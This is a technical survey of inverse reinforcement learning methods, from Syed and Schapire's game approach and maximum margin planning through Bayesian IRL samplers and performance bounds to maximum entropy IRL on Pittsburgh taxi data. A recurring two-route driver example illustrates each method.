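A policy that matches the demonstrator also matches the demonstrator's mistakes. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), proposed a way to improve on a poor demonstrator when the designer knows which features are good and which are bad. They define every feature so that more of it is better and require the weights to be nonnegative and to sum to 1. The learner then plays a game against an opponent who chooses the weights:

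v* = max over policies ψ of min over weights w of [ w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E ].

The learner maximizes the margin by which its reward exceeds the demonstrator's under the least favorable weights. This maximum margin, v*, is never negative, because the learner can always match the demonstrator, and it is positive whenever some policy or mixture of policies does better than the demonstrator on every feature. The learned policy earns at least the demonstrator's reward plus v*, minus a small error.

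Their algorithm adapts a standard method for repeated games. All features start with equal weight. In each round, the learner computes the best policy for the current weights. The algorithm then shrinks each weight by a factor, most for the features on which the new policy compares best with the demonstrator, so the features on which the learner lags gain relative weight. The final policy is an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds. The number of rounds grows with log k, where k is the number of features, compared with k log k for Abbeel and Ng's algorithms.

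Syed and Schapire compared their game method with projection in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One demonstrator drove fast and ignored other cars, with 1.1 collisions per second. Projection reproduced that rate, while the game method drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. Another demonstrator drove slowly, aimed at cars and left the road. Projection also copied this behavior exactly, while the game method drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road.

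The game method also works without a demonstrator if μ_E is set to zero, and in that case it again drove at medium speed without collisions. So the terrible demonstrator had no visible effect on the result, which came from the designer's knowledge that speed is good and collisions are bad. A designer who is unsure of a feature's sign can include both the feature and its negative, but then v* is zero and the method goes back to imitation. The method also cannot improve on the driver with two routes. It chooses the same 80 to 20 mixture, because B is slower, A is hillier, and no mixture beats the driver on both counts.

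Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, removed the rounds of planning. They solve for the policy's occupancy measure x(s,a), defined here without the factor (1 − γ). A table of nonnegative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when the total visits to each state equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals. These conditions are linear, so a single linear program can search over all policies, maximizing a number B such that the learner's total on every feature exceeds the demonstrator's by at least B. Dividing each x(s,a) by the total for its state gives the probability of each action, so the learner does not need to draw a policy at the start of a run.

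On a 48 by 48 grid with 2,304 features, the linear program took 11 seconds, compared with 1,128 to 2,321 seconds for three versions of the game algorithm. The linear program did less well than the game algorithm when demonstrators were flawed. A fast but careless driver had an average value of 8.25 over randomly drawn true weights, compared with 8.84 for the linear program and 9.83 for the game algorithm. That driver already had the highest possible speed score, so B could not rise above zero. Every policy that kept the speed and was no worse on the other features then counted as equally good, and the solver could return any of them. The two methods have the same theoretical guarantee, but Syed and colleagues suggested that the game algorithm's could be made stronger.

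### Making the demonstration win by a margin

A mobile robot typically has a perception system that labels the terrain and a planner that finds the lowest-cost path across it. Engineers used to set the cost of each kind of terrain by hand, watch the robot, and adjust. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) wanted to learn costs that would work on new maps, using paths a person had drawn on many maps with different starts and goals. It did not matter to them whether the person actually had such a cost function, as long as the planner produced the right paths.

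They treated this as structured prediction, in which the output is a whole object made of interdependent parts (here a path) instead of a single label. Let f(y) be the feature totals along path y and L(y) its loss, for instance the number of cells on y that the demonstrated path does not visit. The weights must satisfy, on every map,

w·f(demonstration) + ζ ≥ max over paths y of [ w·f(y) + L(y) ].

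The slack variable ζ measures how far the weights fall short of making the demonstration on a particular map beat every rival path by at least that rival's loss. It is never negative, and it is zero when the weights meet this requirement. A path that strays by two cells may then score almost as well as the demonstration, while one that crosses a lake must score far worse. The method minimizes the average slack plus (λ/2)‖w‖². The penalty on w is necessary because doubling the weights doubles every lead, so without it, scaling up the weights could turn even a tiny lead into any required margin.

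An ordinary planner can find the maximum on the right, even though a map contains an enormous number of paths. The loss adds up cell by cell, so the planner can treat it as extra reward for leaving the demonstrated path. Ratliff and colleagues call this loss-augmented planning. If the demonstration is still the best path when every other path gets a bonus, then without the bonuses it beats each of them by at least the size of that path's bonus.

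Learning then alternates between planning and a small correction. Let y* be the best path with the bonus included. The update is

w ← w − α [ f(y*) − f(demonstration) + λw ],

where α is the step size. If y* crosses more grass than the demonstration, the weight on grass falls and grass becomes more expensive. If the two paths have the same feature totals, only the shrinkage λw remains. The bracket is a subgradient, a stand-in for the gradient where the objective has corners. With a small constant step, the weights quickly reach a neighborhood of the best solution and stay there, and with steps that shrink as 1/t they converge to it more slowly. Any fast planner will do for the inner loop, including A*, the shortest-path algorithm common in robotics. A* needs positive costs, so the method resets any weight that would make a cost negative.

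In one experiment, Ratliff and colleagues gave a planner a single path on a satellite image to learn from. When the path followed the road, the planner kept to roads in a part of the image it had not seen. When the path ran under the trees, the planner kept under the trees instead. In another experiment, which used laser measurements from a helicopter, the learned paths avoided buildings and grass and usually stayed close to the ones a person had drawn.

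Two alternatives to maximum margin planning did worse on the laser data. The first, a classifier trained to predict the next move, was right 70 to 85 percent of the time but produced poor paths. Even at 85 percent, the chance of twenty correct moves in a row is only about 4 percent if the errors are independent. In the second, a trainer labeled regions as low, moderate or high cost. These labels are much more explicit than example paths, and the trainer had already seen the costs that maximum margin planning produced, but the planner's routes were still clearly worse. People seem to be better at showing a good route than at assigning costs to terrain.

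### LEARCH and nonlinear costs

A weighted sum of features can penalize grass lightly on flat ground and heavily on a slope only if someone has already supplied "grass on a slope" as a feature. In *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues (2006) had the learner construct such features itself by training a simple classifier or regression model in each round. They tried this on outdoor navigation and legged robots.

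This line of work led to LEARCH, short for "learning to search". As Fischer explains it, the planner first finds the loss-augmented path under the current costs. A regression then learns a function of the terrain features that is high along the planned path and low along the demonstrated one. The algorithm raises or lowers the cost of all terrain according to this function, plans again, and repeats until the two paths agree. The regression can be a decision tree or a neural network, so the cost can be almost any function of the features. LEARCH updates the logarithm of the cost, which keeps the cost positive without resetting any values. However, a complicated function may fit the demonstrated terrain well but assign strange costs to terrain that appears in no demonstration.

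### When no path is the clear winner

Fischer's main criticism of the margin approach is that it needs an optimal or nearly optimal demonstration. If people take different paths between the same two points, no cost function can make all of those paths the best by a margin. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) turned to a probabilistic model instead because their recorded driving data was noisy and imperfect.

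Slack variables are meant to handle this situation. A demonstration that loses to a rival adds to the total slack, and the method looks for the best compromise. The two routes show how well this works. The first calculation leaves out the two trips on A and sets the loss for taking the wrong route to 1. Route B must then beat route A by at least 1, so −12 ≥ −10 − h + 1, and the smallest possible h is 3.

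Now put the two trips back. Each trip on B has slack max(0, 3 − h), and each trip on A has slack max(0, h − 1). The average over the ten trips is

0.8 · max(0, 3 − h) + 0.2 · max(0, h − 1).

This falls as h rises from 1 to 3 and increases beyond 3, so with a light penalty on weight size the answer is still 3. The slack allowed the method to tolerate two contrary trips. But the answer would also be 3 if the driver had taken B six times out of ten, or all ten times. Squaring the slack, as Ratliff and colleagues did in their experiments, makes the estimate depend on how often the driver took B, and gives h = 2.6 for this driver. With or without squaring, the estimate depends on the unit of loss, which the analyst chose. With a loss of 2 instead of 1, the unsquared version would give h = 4.

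This is harmless for a planner that only chooses between these two roads, because it will take B for any h above 2. But it matters to anyone who wants to know how much the driver dislikes hills, or who plans to use the value of h on a road with three hills.

### Back to the constraints, after 2021

The methods above either choose one reward or do without one. In 2021, Alberto Maria Metelli and colleagues instead set out to estimate every reward that satisfies Ng and Russell's inequalities, which they called the feasible reward set. This set contains every r for which J(π_E; r) = J*(r), where π_E is the demonstrator's policy, J(π; r) is the expected total reward of policy π under reward r, and J*(r) is the highest achievable total. Because the set is uniquely defined, unlike a single reward, one can ask how much data it takes to find it.

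Later work, reviewed in *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025), showed that if the learner can query any state for the demonstrator's action and for where each action leads, the number of queries it needs grows at most with the square of the number of states. That is practical for a small grid but not for controlling a helicopter. *Reward Compatibility* proves that, without further assumptions, the approach fails in large state spaces even in linear MDPs, where known features describe both the rewards and the dynamics. It fails because it tests for exact optimality, so a single state in which the demonstrator's action is unknown can decide whether a reward belongs to the set.

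Their remedy is to call a reward compatible with the demonstrations if the demonstrator's shortfall under it, J*(r) − J(π_E; r), is small. The learner explores the environment once without any reward in mind and builds a model of the dynamics. Given a candidate reward, it then computes the best achievable total in the model, estimates the demonstrator's total from the recordings, and accepts the reward if the difference is below a threshold. Writing S for the number of states, A for the number of actions, H for the number of steps and d for the number of features, and leaving out smaller logarithmic factors, the exploration takes on the order of

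H³SA(S + log(1/δ)) / ε² samples in a small MDP, and H⁵d(d + log(1/δ)) / ε² in a linear MDP.

The second expression does not depend on S, so the state space can be arbitrarily large if a modest number of features describes it. Lazzati and colleagues also give a version for fixed datasets, though only for small MDPs, and allow for demonstrators who fall short of optimal by an amount within a known range.

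For the driver with two routes, the exact feasible set contains only h = 2, because only an indifferent driver could be optimal while using both roads. Measured in minutes per trip, the shortfall is 0.2(h − 2) when h is above 2 and 0.8(2 − h) when it is below. An analyst who allows a shortfall of 0.2 minutes per trip would accept any h from 1.75 to 3. This range conveys the uncertainty better than any single number, although its width again depends on the threshold. Compatibility also does not remove the old degeneracy, since the all-zero reward still passes and dividing any reward by ten divides its shortfall by ten.

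A machine in a new environment needs one policy, even when the compatible rewards have different optimal policies. Lazzati and Metelli proposed in 2025 to plan with the centroid, or average, of the rewards in a bounded part of the feasible set. Total reward is linear in r, so the best policy for the average reward also has the highest average total across those rewards. Averaging avoids the extreme answers that come from maximizing the gap, but the result still depends on the bound. If the driver always took route B and the analyst considered values of h up to 10, the feasible values would run from 2 to 10 and average 6. With an upper limit of 20, the same trips would give an average of 11.

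## From 2007: Bayesian inference over rewards, and bounds on policy performance

An average over compatible rewards depends on which rewards the analyst allows and how much weight each one gets. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) introduced a Bayesian approach that makes both choices explicit. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over reward functions, and updates it with the demonstrations. The width of the updated distribution, called the posterior, shows how much uncertainty about the reward remains.

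### Prior, likelihood and posterior

For a reward function R and demonstrations D, Bayes' theorem gives

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) · P(R).

The prior P(R) encodes what the analyst knows about the rewards in advance. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for someone who knows only the range of the rewards, and a Gaussian or Laplace prior centered on zero if most states probably have negligible rewards. They also built a prior for adventure games in which an agent searches a dungeon for treasure. Similar situations in these games tend to have similar rewards. For example, a locked door hardly matters once the agent has the treasure. In simulated games, this prior gave more accurate reward estimates than the uniform and Gaussian priors.

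The likelihood P(D | R) is softmax choice, multiplied over all recorded steps:

P(D | R) = Π exp(βQ*(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ*(s,b)).

Here β is 1/τ, the inverse of the noise scale, and Q* is the ordinary optimal Q-function for R. The model describes a demonstrator who makes random errors now but values each action as if they will make no errors later. In Rust's model, by contrast, the agent's values include future shocks. The product also requires the demonstrator to follow one fixed policy and to pursue the reward without exploring.

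For the driver with two routes, Q(B) − Q(A) = h − 2. With τ = 1 and a flat prior on h from 0 to 10, eight trips on B and two on A give

P(h | D) ∝ exp(8(h − 2)) / (1 + exp(h − 2))¹⁰.

This curve peaks at h = 3.39, the same value Rust's model gave, because a flat prior doesn't move the peak. The curvature there implies a standard deviation of about 0.8. The exact standard deviation is closer to 0.9, and the mean is 3.59, because the curve has a longer tail on the right, since only two trips count against high values of h while eight count against low ones. There is about a 2 percent probability that h is below 2, which would make A the driver's better route. If the driver had taken B on 80 of 100 trips, the peak would still be at 3.39, but the standard deviation would fall to 0.25.

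### PolicyWalk

With one unknown number, a computer can simply evaluate the curve at many points. With a separate reward for each of a hundred states it cannot, and Ramachandran and Amir used Markov chain Monte Carlo instead. This is a random walk that, in the long run, visits each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability. Their sampler, PolicyWalk, moves on a grid of possible reward functions:

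1. Pick a random reward function R and compute its optimal policy π.
2. Pick a neighboring reward function R' at random, for instance one that differs slightly in a single state.
3. Compute the Q-values of π under R'. This only requires linear equations, because the policy is fixed.
4. If some other action now beats π's action in any state, update π with a few rounds of planning.
5. Move to R' with probability min(1, P(R' | D) / P(R | D)), and otherwise stay at R. Return to step 2.

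The unknown constant in Bayes' theorem cancels out of the ratio in step 5. In the route example, with a step size of 2, the sampler always accepts a move from h = 5 to h = 3, but accepts the reverse move only 26 percent of the time.

Ramachandran and Amir proved that with N states and a uniform prior over rewards, the walk gets close to the posterior in a number of steps that grows as N². The proof requires the largest reward to shrink as 1/N. Rescaling all rewards leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so they regard this requirement as harmless, but rescaling also changes the softmax probabilities. If β stays fixed while the rewards shrink, the assumed demonstrator becomes almost random, and if β grows to compensate, the proof no longer gives a useful bound.

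They tested PolicyWalk on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states. The demonstrators were imperfect. One had not quite finished learning, and another planned only a limited number of steps ahead. PolicyWalk recovered more accurate rewards and better policies than Ng and Russell's algorithm, which assumes an optimal demonstrator.

### Which reward should a machine optimize?

A machine has to act on the posterior somehow. As with the centroid of a feasible set, averaging works because a fixed policy's total reward is linear in R:

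E[V^π(R)] = V^π(E[R]).

The policy loss is V*(R) − V^π(R), where V*(R) is the best achievable value. The first term doesn't depend on π, so the policy with the smallest expected loss is the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward. Ramachandran and Amir state the result for a wider family of losses, but the argument works only when the loss is linear. Someone who considers one disaster worse than many small losses needs to know more about the posterior than its mean.

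In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Choi and Kim argued for using the posterior's peak, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, instead of its mean. Their example is a chain of five states with true rewards of 0.1, 0, 0, 0 and 1. One action usually moves right, and the other returns to the first state. The demonstrator always chooses the action that moves right, which is optimal. Even with a prior centered on the true rewards, the posterior mean makes it optimal to stay in the first state and collect its small reward forever, while the MAP estimate gives the correct policy.

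This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns the average loss over all rewards that remain plausible, not the loss under any particular one. Still, the MAP estimate did better in Choi and Kim's tests. On a 24 by 24 grid with 36 features and the correct Gaussian prior, the policy for the posterior mean lost 2.21 in value and the MAP policy lost 0.16. With 144 features, the losses were closer, at 0.54 for the posterior mean and 0.45 for MAP. In a simulated car race, a fast demonstrator reached the goal in 20 steps on average, compared with 25 for the MAP policy and 33 for the policy based on the mean.

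Choi and Kim also showed that many earlier methods compute a MAP estimate, if exp(βf) replaces the likelihood and f is a suitable measure of fit:

| Method | Measure of fit f | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell, from trajectories | minus the demonstrator's shortfall | uniform |
| Maximum margin planning, without the loss bonus | minus the shortfall, or minus its square | Gaussian |
| Syed and Schapire's game | smallest margin over the demonstrator on any feature | uniform |
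| Maximum entropy | log probability of the demonstrated paths | uniform |

Taking logarithms turns a Gaussian prior into a penalty on squared weights, the penalty used in maximum margin planning. The table shows what preference each method builds in. However, for most of these methods exp(βf) isn't a probability of the data under any model of the demonstrator, so the "posterior" has a meaningful peak but its width is a poor measure of uncertainty.

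### A planning problem for every sample

PolicyWalk has to keep its optimal policy up to date at each step. On a small grid this takes a few rounds of planning, but in a large environment it can mean training a neural network for hours, thousands of times over. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced sampling with variational inference, which picks a simple family of distributions and searches for the member closest to the posterior. Their method, AVRIL, trains two networks together. One outputs a mean and variance for the reward, which define a distribution q, and the other outputs Q-values. For each recorded transition from (s,a) to (s',a'), training maximizes

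log π(a | s) − KL(q ‖ prior) + λ log q( Q(s,a) − γQ(s',a') ).

The first term favors correct predictions of the demonstrator's actions. The second keeps q near the prior by penalizing the distance between the two distributions. The third keeps the two networks consistent, because Q(s,a) − γQ(s',a') is the reward that the Q-values imply.

Chan and van der Schaar applied AVRIL to intensive-care records to predict whether doctors would put a patient on a ventilator. AVRIL had the highest accuracy of the methods they compared, and the reward it inferred for ventilation rose as blood oxygen fell below average. This pattern is plausible, but nobody knows the doctors' true reward, so the experiment can't show whether AVRIL's uncertainty estimates are right.

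Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, returned to sampling but reversed the calculation. Going from rewards to Q-values requires planning, while going back takes one line:

R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[ maxₐ′ Q(s',a') ].

Their sampler, ValueWalk, therefore proposes Q-values, computes the rewards they imply, and evaluates the prior on those rewards. With a smooth version of the maximum, it can also use the gradient of the posterior to propose long moves that it will probably accept. The table gives the seconds needed per effective sample, where the count of effective samples corrects for the similarity of successive samples.

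| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.9 | 9.0 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk with gradients | 0.8 | 4.2 | 18 |
| ValueWalk | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Bajgar and colleagues compared the posteriors from PolicyWalk and ValueWalk on the smallest grid and found that they agreed. The goal's true reward was 10, but the posterior also included mildly negative values for it, provided the other states had negative rewards too, because an agent may head for the goal just to end the episode and avoid further negative rewards.

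AVRIL's posteriors on the same grid were far too narrow, because it learns a single Q-function and ties the rewards to it. But it took only 1 to 5 minutes on simulated control tasks where ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies how to choose new demonstrations, found a variational method's uncertainty estimates too unreliable and used PolicyWalk and ValueWalk instead.

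Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined the two ideas in a method called QVIRL. A network outputs a mean and standard deviation for every Q-value, along with a vector that determines how strongly any two Q-values correlate, since Q-values along a path depend on one another. To get a distribution over rewards, QVIRL needs the distribution of the largest of several Gaussian variables. No exact formula exists, so it takes the variables in pairs and approximates the larger of each pair with a new Gaussian.

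On 100 random 8 by 8 grids, QVIRL's 90 percent intervals contained the true reward in 90 percent of states, compared with 89 percent for ValueWalk and 52 percent for AVRIL. On a scale where random behavior scores 0 and optimal behavior 100, policies based on the mean scored 71 for QVIRL, 75 for ValueWalk and −22 for AVRIL. QVIRL also learned two Atari games from raw pixels, scoring 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, which fits a single Q-function, scored 20.0 and 740. Training took 2 to 15 minutes on one processor core for the smaller tasks, and about 90 minutes and 7 hours on a graphics processor for the two games. Learning a posterior over rewards now reduces performance only slightly, even with image inputs.

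### From a posterior to a guarantee

Before a hospital lets a robot lift patients, it will want to know how badly the robot's policy might perform. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee relies on a concentration bound, which limits how far an average over independent demonstrations can differ from its expected value. The guarantee holds for every possible weight vector, so it is very conservative.

*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) first derived a tighter worst-case bound as a baseline. If the absolute values of the reward weights sum to 1, the worst possible reward puts all its weight on the feature where the policy and the demonstrator differ most, so the bound is the size of that difference. For a policy that always takes route B, the differences from the driver's averages are 0.4 minutes and 0.2 hills, so the bound is 0.4.

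This bound comes from a reward under which the driver cares only about minutes, and the eight trips on B make that reward unlikely. The loss can also exceed the bound, because the bound assumes an optimal demonstrator. If the driver cared only about minutes, always taking B would lose 2 minutes per trip compared with A, which is five times the bound.

Brown and Niekum's own method considers rewards in proportion to their posterior probability. It bounds the value-at-risk, a term from finance for the loss that a policy stays within with a chosen probability α, such as 95 percent:

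1. Draw N reward functions from the posterior with a version of PolicyWalk that keeps the absolute weights summing to 1.
2. For each one, compute the policy's loss V*(R) − V^π(R).
3. Sort the losses from smallest to largest.
4. Report the k-th loss, where k = Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½, rounded up.

The number of sampled losses below the true α-quantile follows a binomial distribution with mean Nα. The middle term is a safety margin, with z = 1.645 for 95 percent confidence. With 1,000 samples and α = 0.95, the method reports the 961st loss instead of the 950th. The formula treats the samples as independent, but successive steps of a random walk are correlated, so the actual confidence is somewhat lower than 95 percent.

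For the driver's ten trips, always taking B has a 95 percent value-at-risk of zero, because h exceeds 2 with 98 percent probability. The value-at-risk of always taking A is about 3.2 minutes. The worst cases in the prior are 2 minutes for B and 8 minutes for A.

In grid navigation and simulated driving, Brown and Niekum found their bound tighter and more accurate than the feature-count bound. It also needed several orders of magnitude fewer demonstrations than earlier high-confidence bounds. Part of that reduction comes from giving a weaker guarantee, since a 95 percent value-at-risk ignores the worst 5 percent of the posterior. The bound can also guide data collection. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the robot asks for help in the states where its value-at-risk is highest.

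Computing V*(R) requires planning again for every sample. In 2020, Daniel Brown and colleagues avoided this with Bayesian REX, which builds on T-REX, a method for learning rewards from ranked demonstrations. The data are judgments that one demonstration is better than another, and the likelihood is a softmax over the two demonstrations' total rewards, so evaluating it requires no Q-values. A neural network first learns features from game images, and the sampler then varies only the weights of the last layer, so a laptop could draw 100,000 reward functions in about five minutes.

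Bayesian REX learned to play Atari games without seeing the score, and performed as well as or better than leading methods that estimate a single reward. Its bounds on policy performance helped detect policies that exploit errors in the learned reward. But it needs the rankings, which aren't always available, as Chan and van der Schaar point out.

Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner keep asking for demonstrations until its policy is "probably approximately correct" (PAC). This means that with posterior probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's loss is at most ε. The learner chooses the starting state whose demonstration should reveal the most about whether its current actions are correct, nearly correct or wrong. If no policy meets the criterion yet, some state must still offer a minimum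 amount of such information. The initial uncertainty is finite, so the process has to end. With |S| states and |A| actions, the expected number of queries is at most

4H|A|²(|A| − 1)³|S| / ( δ(1 − e^−β(1−γ)ε)² ),

where H bounds the initial uncertainty. For 100 states, five actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, this comes to about nine trillion queries. In a test on a 10 by 10 grid with two starting states, a variant that gives more weight to frequently visited states met the criterion within 50. The formula proves that learning will finish, but it is useless for planning a budget.

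### When the model is wrong

All these probabilities assume that the model is correct. The "95 percent" in Brown and Niekum's bound covers the error from drawing a limited number of samples, and Bajgar and colleagues' δ is a probability under the posterior. Neither accounts for a wrong choice model or a missing feature. The accuracy of QVIRL's intervals has the same limitation, because the learner in that experiment used the same β and prior that had generated the data.

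Bajgar and colleagues also gave QVIRL wrong values of β. With few demonstrations, it performed best when it assumed a noisier demonstrator than the real one. With more demonstrations, the correct value became more important, but slightly underestimating the demonstrator's rationality was still safer than overestimating it.

If the model is wrong, more data can make an analyst more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose the driver's noise scale τ is 0.5, so that taking B 80 percent of the time implies h = 2.69. An analyst who assumes τ = 1 assigns 14 percent probability to h ≤ 2.69 after ten trips, and only about 0.1 percent after a hundred. More trips on the same roads also don't reveal a missing feature. If the driver takes B partly to avoid an unrecorded school on route A, a value-at-risk bound for a third road with a hill but no school will be narrow and wrong.

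## 2008 to 2010: maximum entropy and maximum causal entropy

Abbeel and Ng's algorithms accept any policy or mixture of policies that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations, and many usually do. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives an extreme example. A driver covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both totals by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip except one, on which it drives in circles until it reaches them. This model earns the same total reward as the driver but is useless for predicting where the driver will go.

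The same group's *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* chooses the matching distribution with the highest entropy, following a principle that the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957 for choosing among distributions that fit the known facts. Entropy, −Σ P log P, measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. A distribution concentrated on the single trip in circles has very low entropy. The maximum entropy solution spreads the interstate miles over many trips and favors particular streets only as much as the feature totals require.

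### From entropy to a reward

Let y be a path, f(y) its feature totals and μ_E the demonstrator's average totals. For now, actions have certain outcomes. The problem is to maximize −Σ P(y) log P(y) subject to two constraints: Σ P(y)f(y) = μ_E and Σ P(y) = 1. The method of Lagrange multipliers attaches a price to each constraint, w for the features and λ for the sum, and gives

L = −Σ P(y) log P(y) + w·( Σ P(y)f(y) − μ_E ) + λ( Σ P(y) − 1 ).

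Setting the derivative with respect to each P(y) to zero gives −log P(y) − 1 + w·f(y) + λ = 0. Therefore log P(y) equals w·f(y) plus a constant, and since the probabilities sum to 1,

P(y) = exp(w·f(y)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(w·f(y)) over all paths.

The Lagrange multipliers w now serve as reward weights. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and an extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. The method assigns probabilities to paths and returns a single set of weights. Gammelli and colleagues instead introduce it as a search for a distribution over reward functions, which is easy to confuse with Bayesian IRL.

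Substituting the solution back into L leaves log Z(w) − w·μ_E, and the optimal w minimizes this expression. The average log probability of the recorded paths is its negative, w·μ_E − log Z(w), so the weights that solve the entropy problem are also the maximum likelihood weights for this path model.

The derivative of log Z(w) is the model's own average feature totals, so the gradient of the log likelihood is

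μ_E − E[f(y)],

the demonstrator's feature expectations minus the learner's. If the model uses too much interstate, the weight on interstate falls. The likelihood has no false peaks, so small steps along the gradient lead to the best fit, if a finite one exists.

### Backward pass, forward pass, update

A city has far too many paths to list, but the algorithm can compute the averages one intersection at a time:

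1. Backward pass. Set Z = 1 at the destination and 0 elsewhere. Then repeatedly set Z(s) = Σₐ exp(r(s,a)) Z(s'), where s' is the state that action a leads to. After enough rounds, Z(s) is the sum of exp(reward) over all paths from s to the destination, up to a fixed length.
2. Compute the policy π(a | s) = exp(r(s,a)) Z(s') / Z(s), which is the share of that sum belonging to paths that begin with a.
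3. Forward pass. Put probability 1 on the starting point and push it through the network with this policy, adding up the expected visits to each road.
4. Multiply the visits by the features of each road to get E[f(y)], then change the weights by a small step along μ_E − E[f(y)]. Return to step 1.

Taking logarithms in step 1 gives log Z(s) = log Σₐ exp(r(s,a) + log Z(s')). This is the soft Bellman equation that results from Rust's hidden shocks, with no discounting and a noise scale of 1.

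### Label bias

Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood also applies a softmax at every step, but to ordinary optimal Q-values. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the difference with three equally good paths from A to B. One path leaves A by its own road, while the other two share a first road and then split. With ordinary Q-values, both first roads look equally good, so the path with its own road gets 50 percent of the probability and the other two get 25 percent each. This effect is called label bias, a term from research on labeling sequences such as sentences. It occurs because the softmax divides probability separately at each junction, so a path with more branching gets less.

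The distortion can make a worse path more probable than a better one. If one of the two branching paths has a reward 0.1 higher than the other paths, the step-by-step model gives it 28 percent and the lone path 48 percent. The maximum entropy model gives the best path 36 percent and the others 32 percent each. It avoids the reversal because its backward pass computes a Z for the shared road that counts both paths that continue from it.

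Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, add that fitting the step-by-step model can get stuck at a local maximum of the likelihood. But counting paths can give worse predictions when some paths are nearly identical. If the two branching paths differ only in which side of a small square they pass, a driver probably thinks of them as one route, and 50-25-25 is the better prediction. Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem, in which half the buses are painted another color and the model counts them as a new way to travel.

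### The price of a hill

For the driver with two routes, let the weights on minutes and hills be w_m and w_h. The log odds of choosing route B must again match the recorded trips:

2w_m − w_h = log 4 ≈ 1.39.

Fixing w_m at −1 gives 3.39 minutes per hill, as in Rust's model with τ = 1. The size of the weights replaces the noise scale here, so setting w_m to −2 corresponds to τ = 0.5 and gives 2.69 minutes per hill. Both answers reproduce the ten trips exactly.

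If the weight on minutes isn't fixed, the result depends on the starting weights. With both weights at zero, the model gives each route a probability of one half and averages 11 minutes and 0.5 hills, so the gradient is +0.6 for minutes and −0.3 for hills. Every later step points in the same direction, and gradient ascent stops at weights of about +0.55 and −0.28. The model then matches the driver perfectly, but the positive weight on minutes implies that the driver enjoys long trips, the same absurd result that the projection algorithm produced.

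The assumed noise level affects predictions once the roads change. Suppose a new road has three hills but saves nine minutes compared with a flat one. The predicted chance that the driver takes it is 24 percent with h = 3.39 and τ = 1, but 86 percent with h = 2.69 and τ = 0.5. An analyst who reports an estimate of h should therefore also report the assumed τ.

If the driver had taken B on all ten trips, no finite weight could match an average of zero hills, and h would grow without limit. A penalty on large weights keeps h finite, but the strength of the penalty then determines its value.

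### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

The group developed the method to predict drivers' routes. They recorded 25 Yellow Cab drivers with GPS for 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles in over 3,000 hours. They modeled the road network as an MDP with more than 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 possible transitions. Each destination defined a slightly different MDP, but all shared the same reward weights. The 22 features were miles of road by type, speed and number of lanes, plus the number of turns of each kind.

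The researchers split the recordings into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30 percent as too short, too noisy or too full of loops. They trained on 20 percent of the rest and tested on the other 7,403 trips. Each model predicted the route from the start and destination.

| Model | Distance shared with the actual route | Trips with at least 90% shared |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
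| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Step-by-step softmax, most likely path | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Step-by-step softmax, lowest-cost path | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The improvements are statistically significant, but the maximum entropy model leads the step-by-step model by only one or two percentage points. It assigned the actual routes nearly three times as much probability, on a geometric average. Part of that gap may come from a shortcut that restricted the maximum entropy model to a limited class of reasonably good paths, which left fewer alternatives to divide the probability among.

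*Navigate Like a Cabbie* used the same recordings but trained on 80 percent of the trips. It added the time of day, traffic reports and a separate cost for each road segment, which can account for whatever the listed features miss. Predicted routes now shared 82.6 percent of their distance with the actual ones, and 61 percent of trips passed the 90 percent test. The training set also grew, so turn prediction is a better measure of the value of context. On 55,725 choices at intersections, the model was right 91.0 percent of the time without context and 93.2 percent with it.

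The best model that predicted turns directly from past turns was right 86.2 percent of the time. Such models need separate examples for each situation. When the researchers gave one of them the exact destination, as a cell in a grid of four million, its accuracy fell from 85.8 to 59.3 percent because hardly any past trips had ended in the same cell. A reward model avoids this loss because its road costs don't depend on the destination.

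The model can also guess the destination of an unfinished trip. For a car that started at A and is now at B, Bayes' theorem gives

P(destination | path so far) ∝ P(destination) · Z(B → destination) / Z(A → destination).

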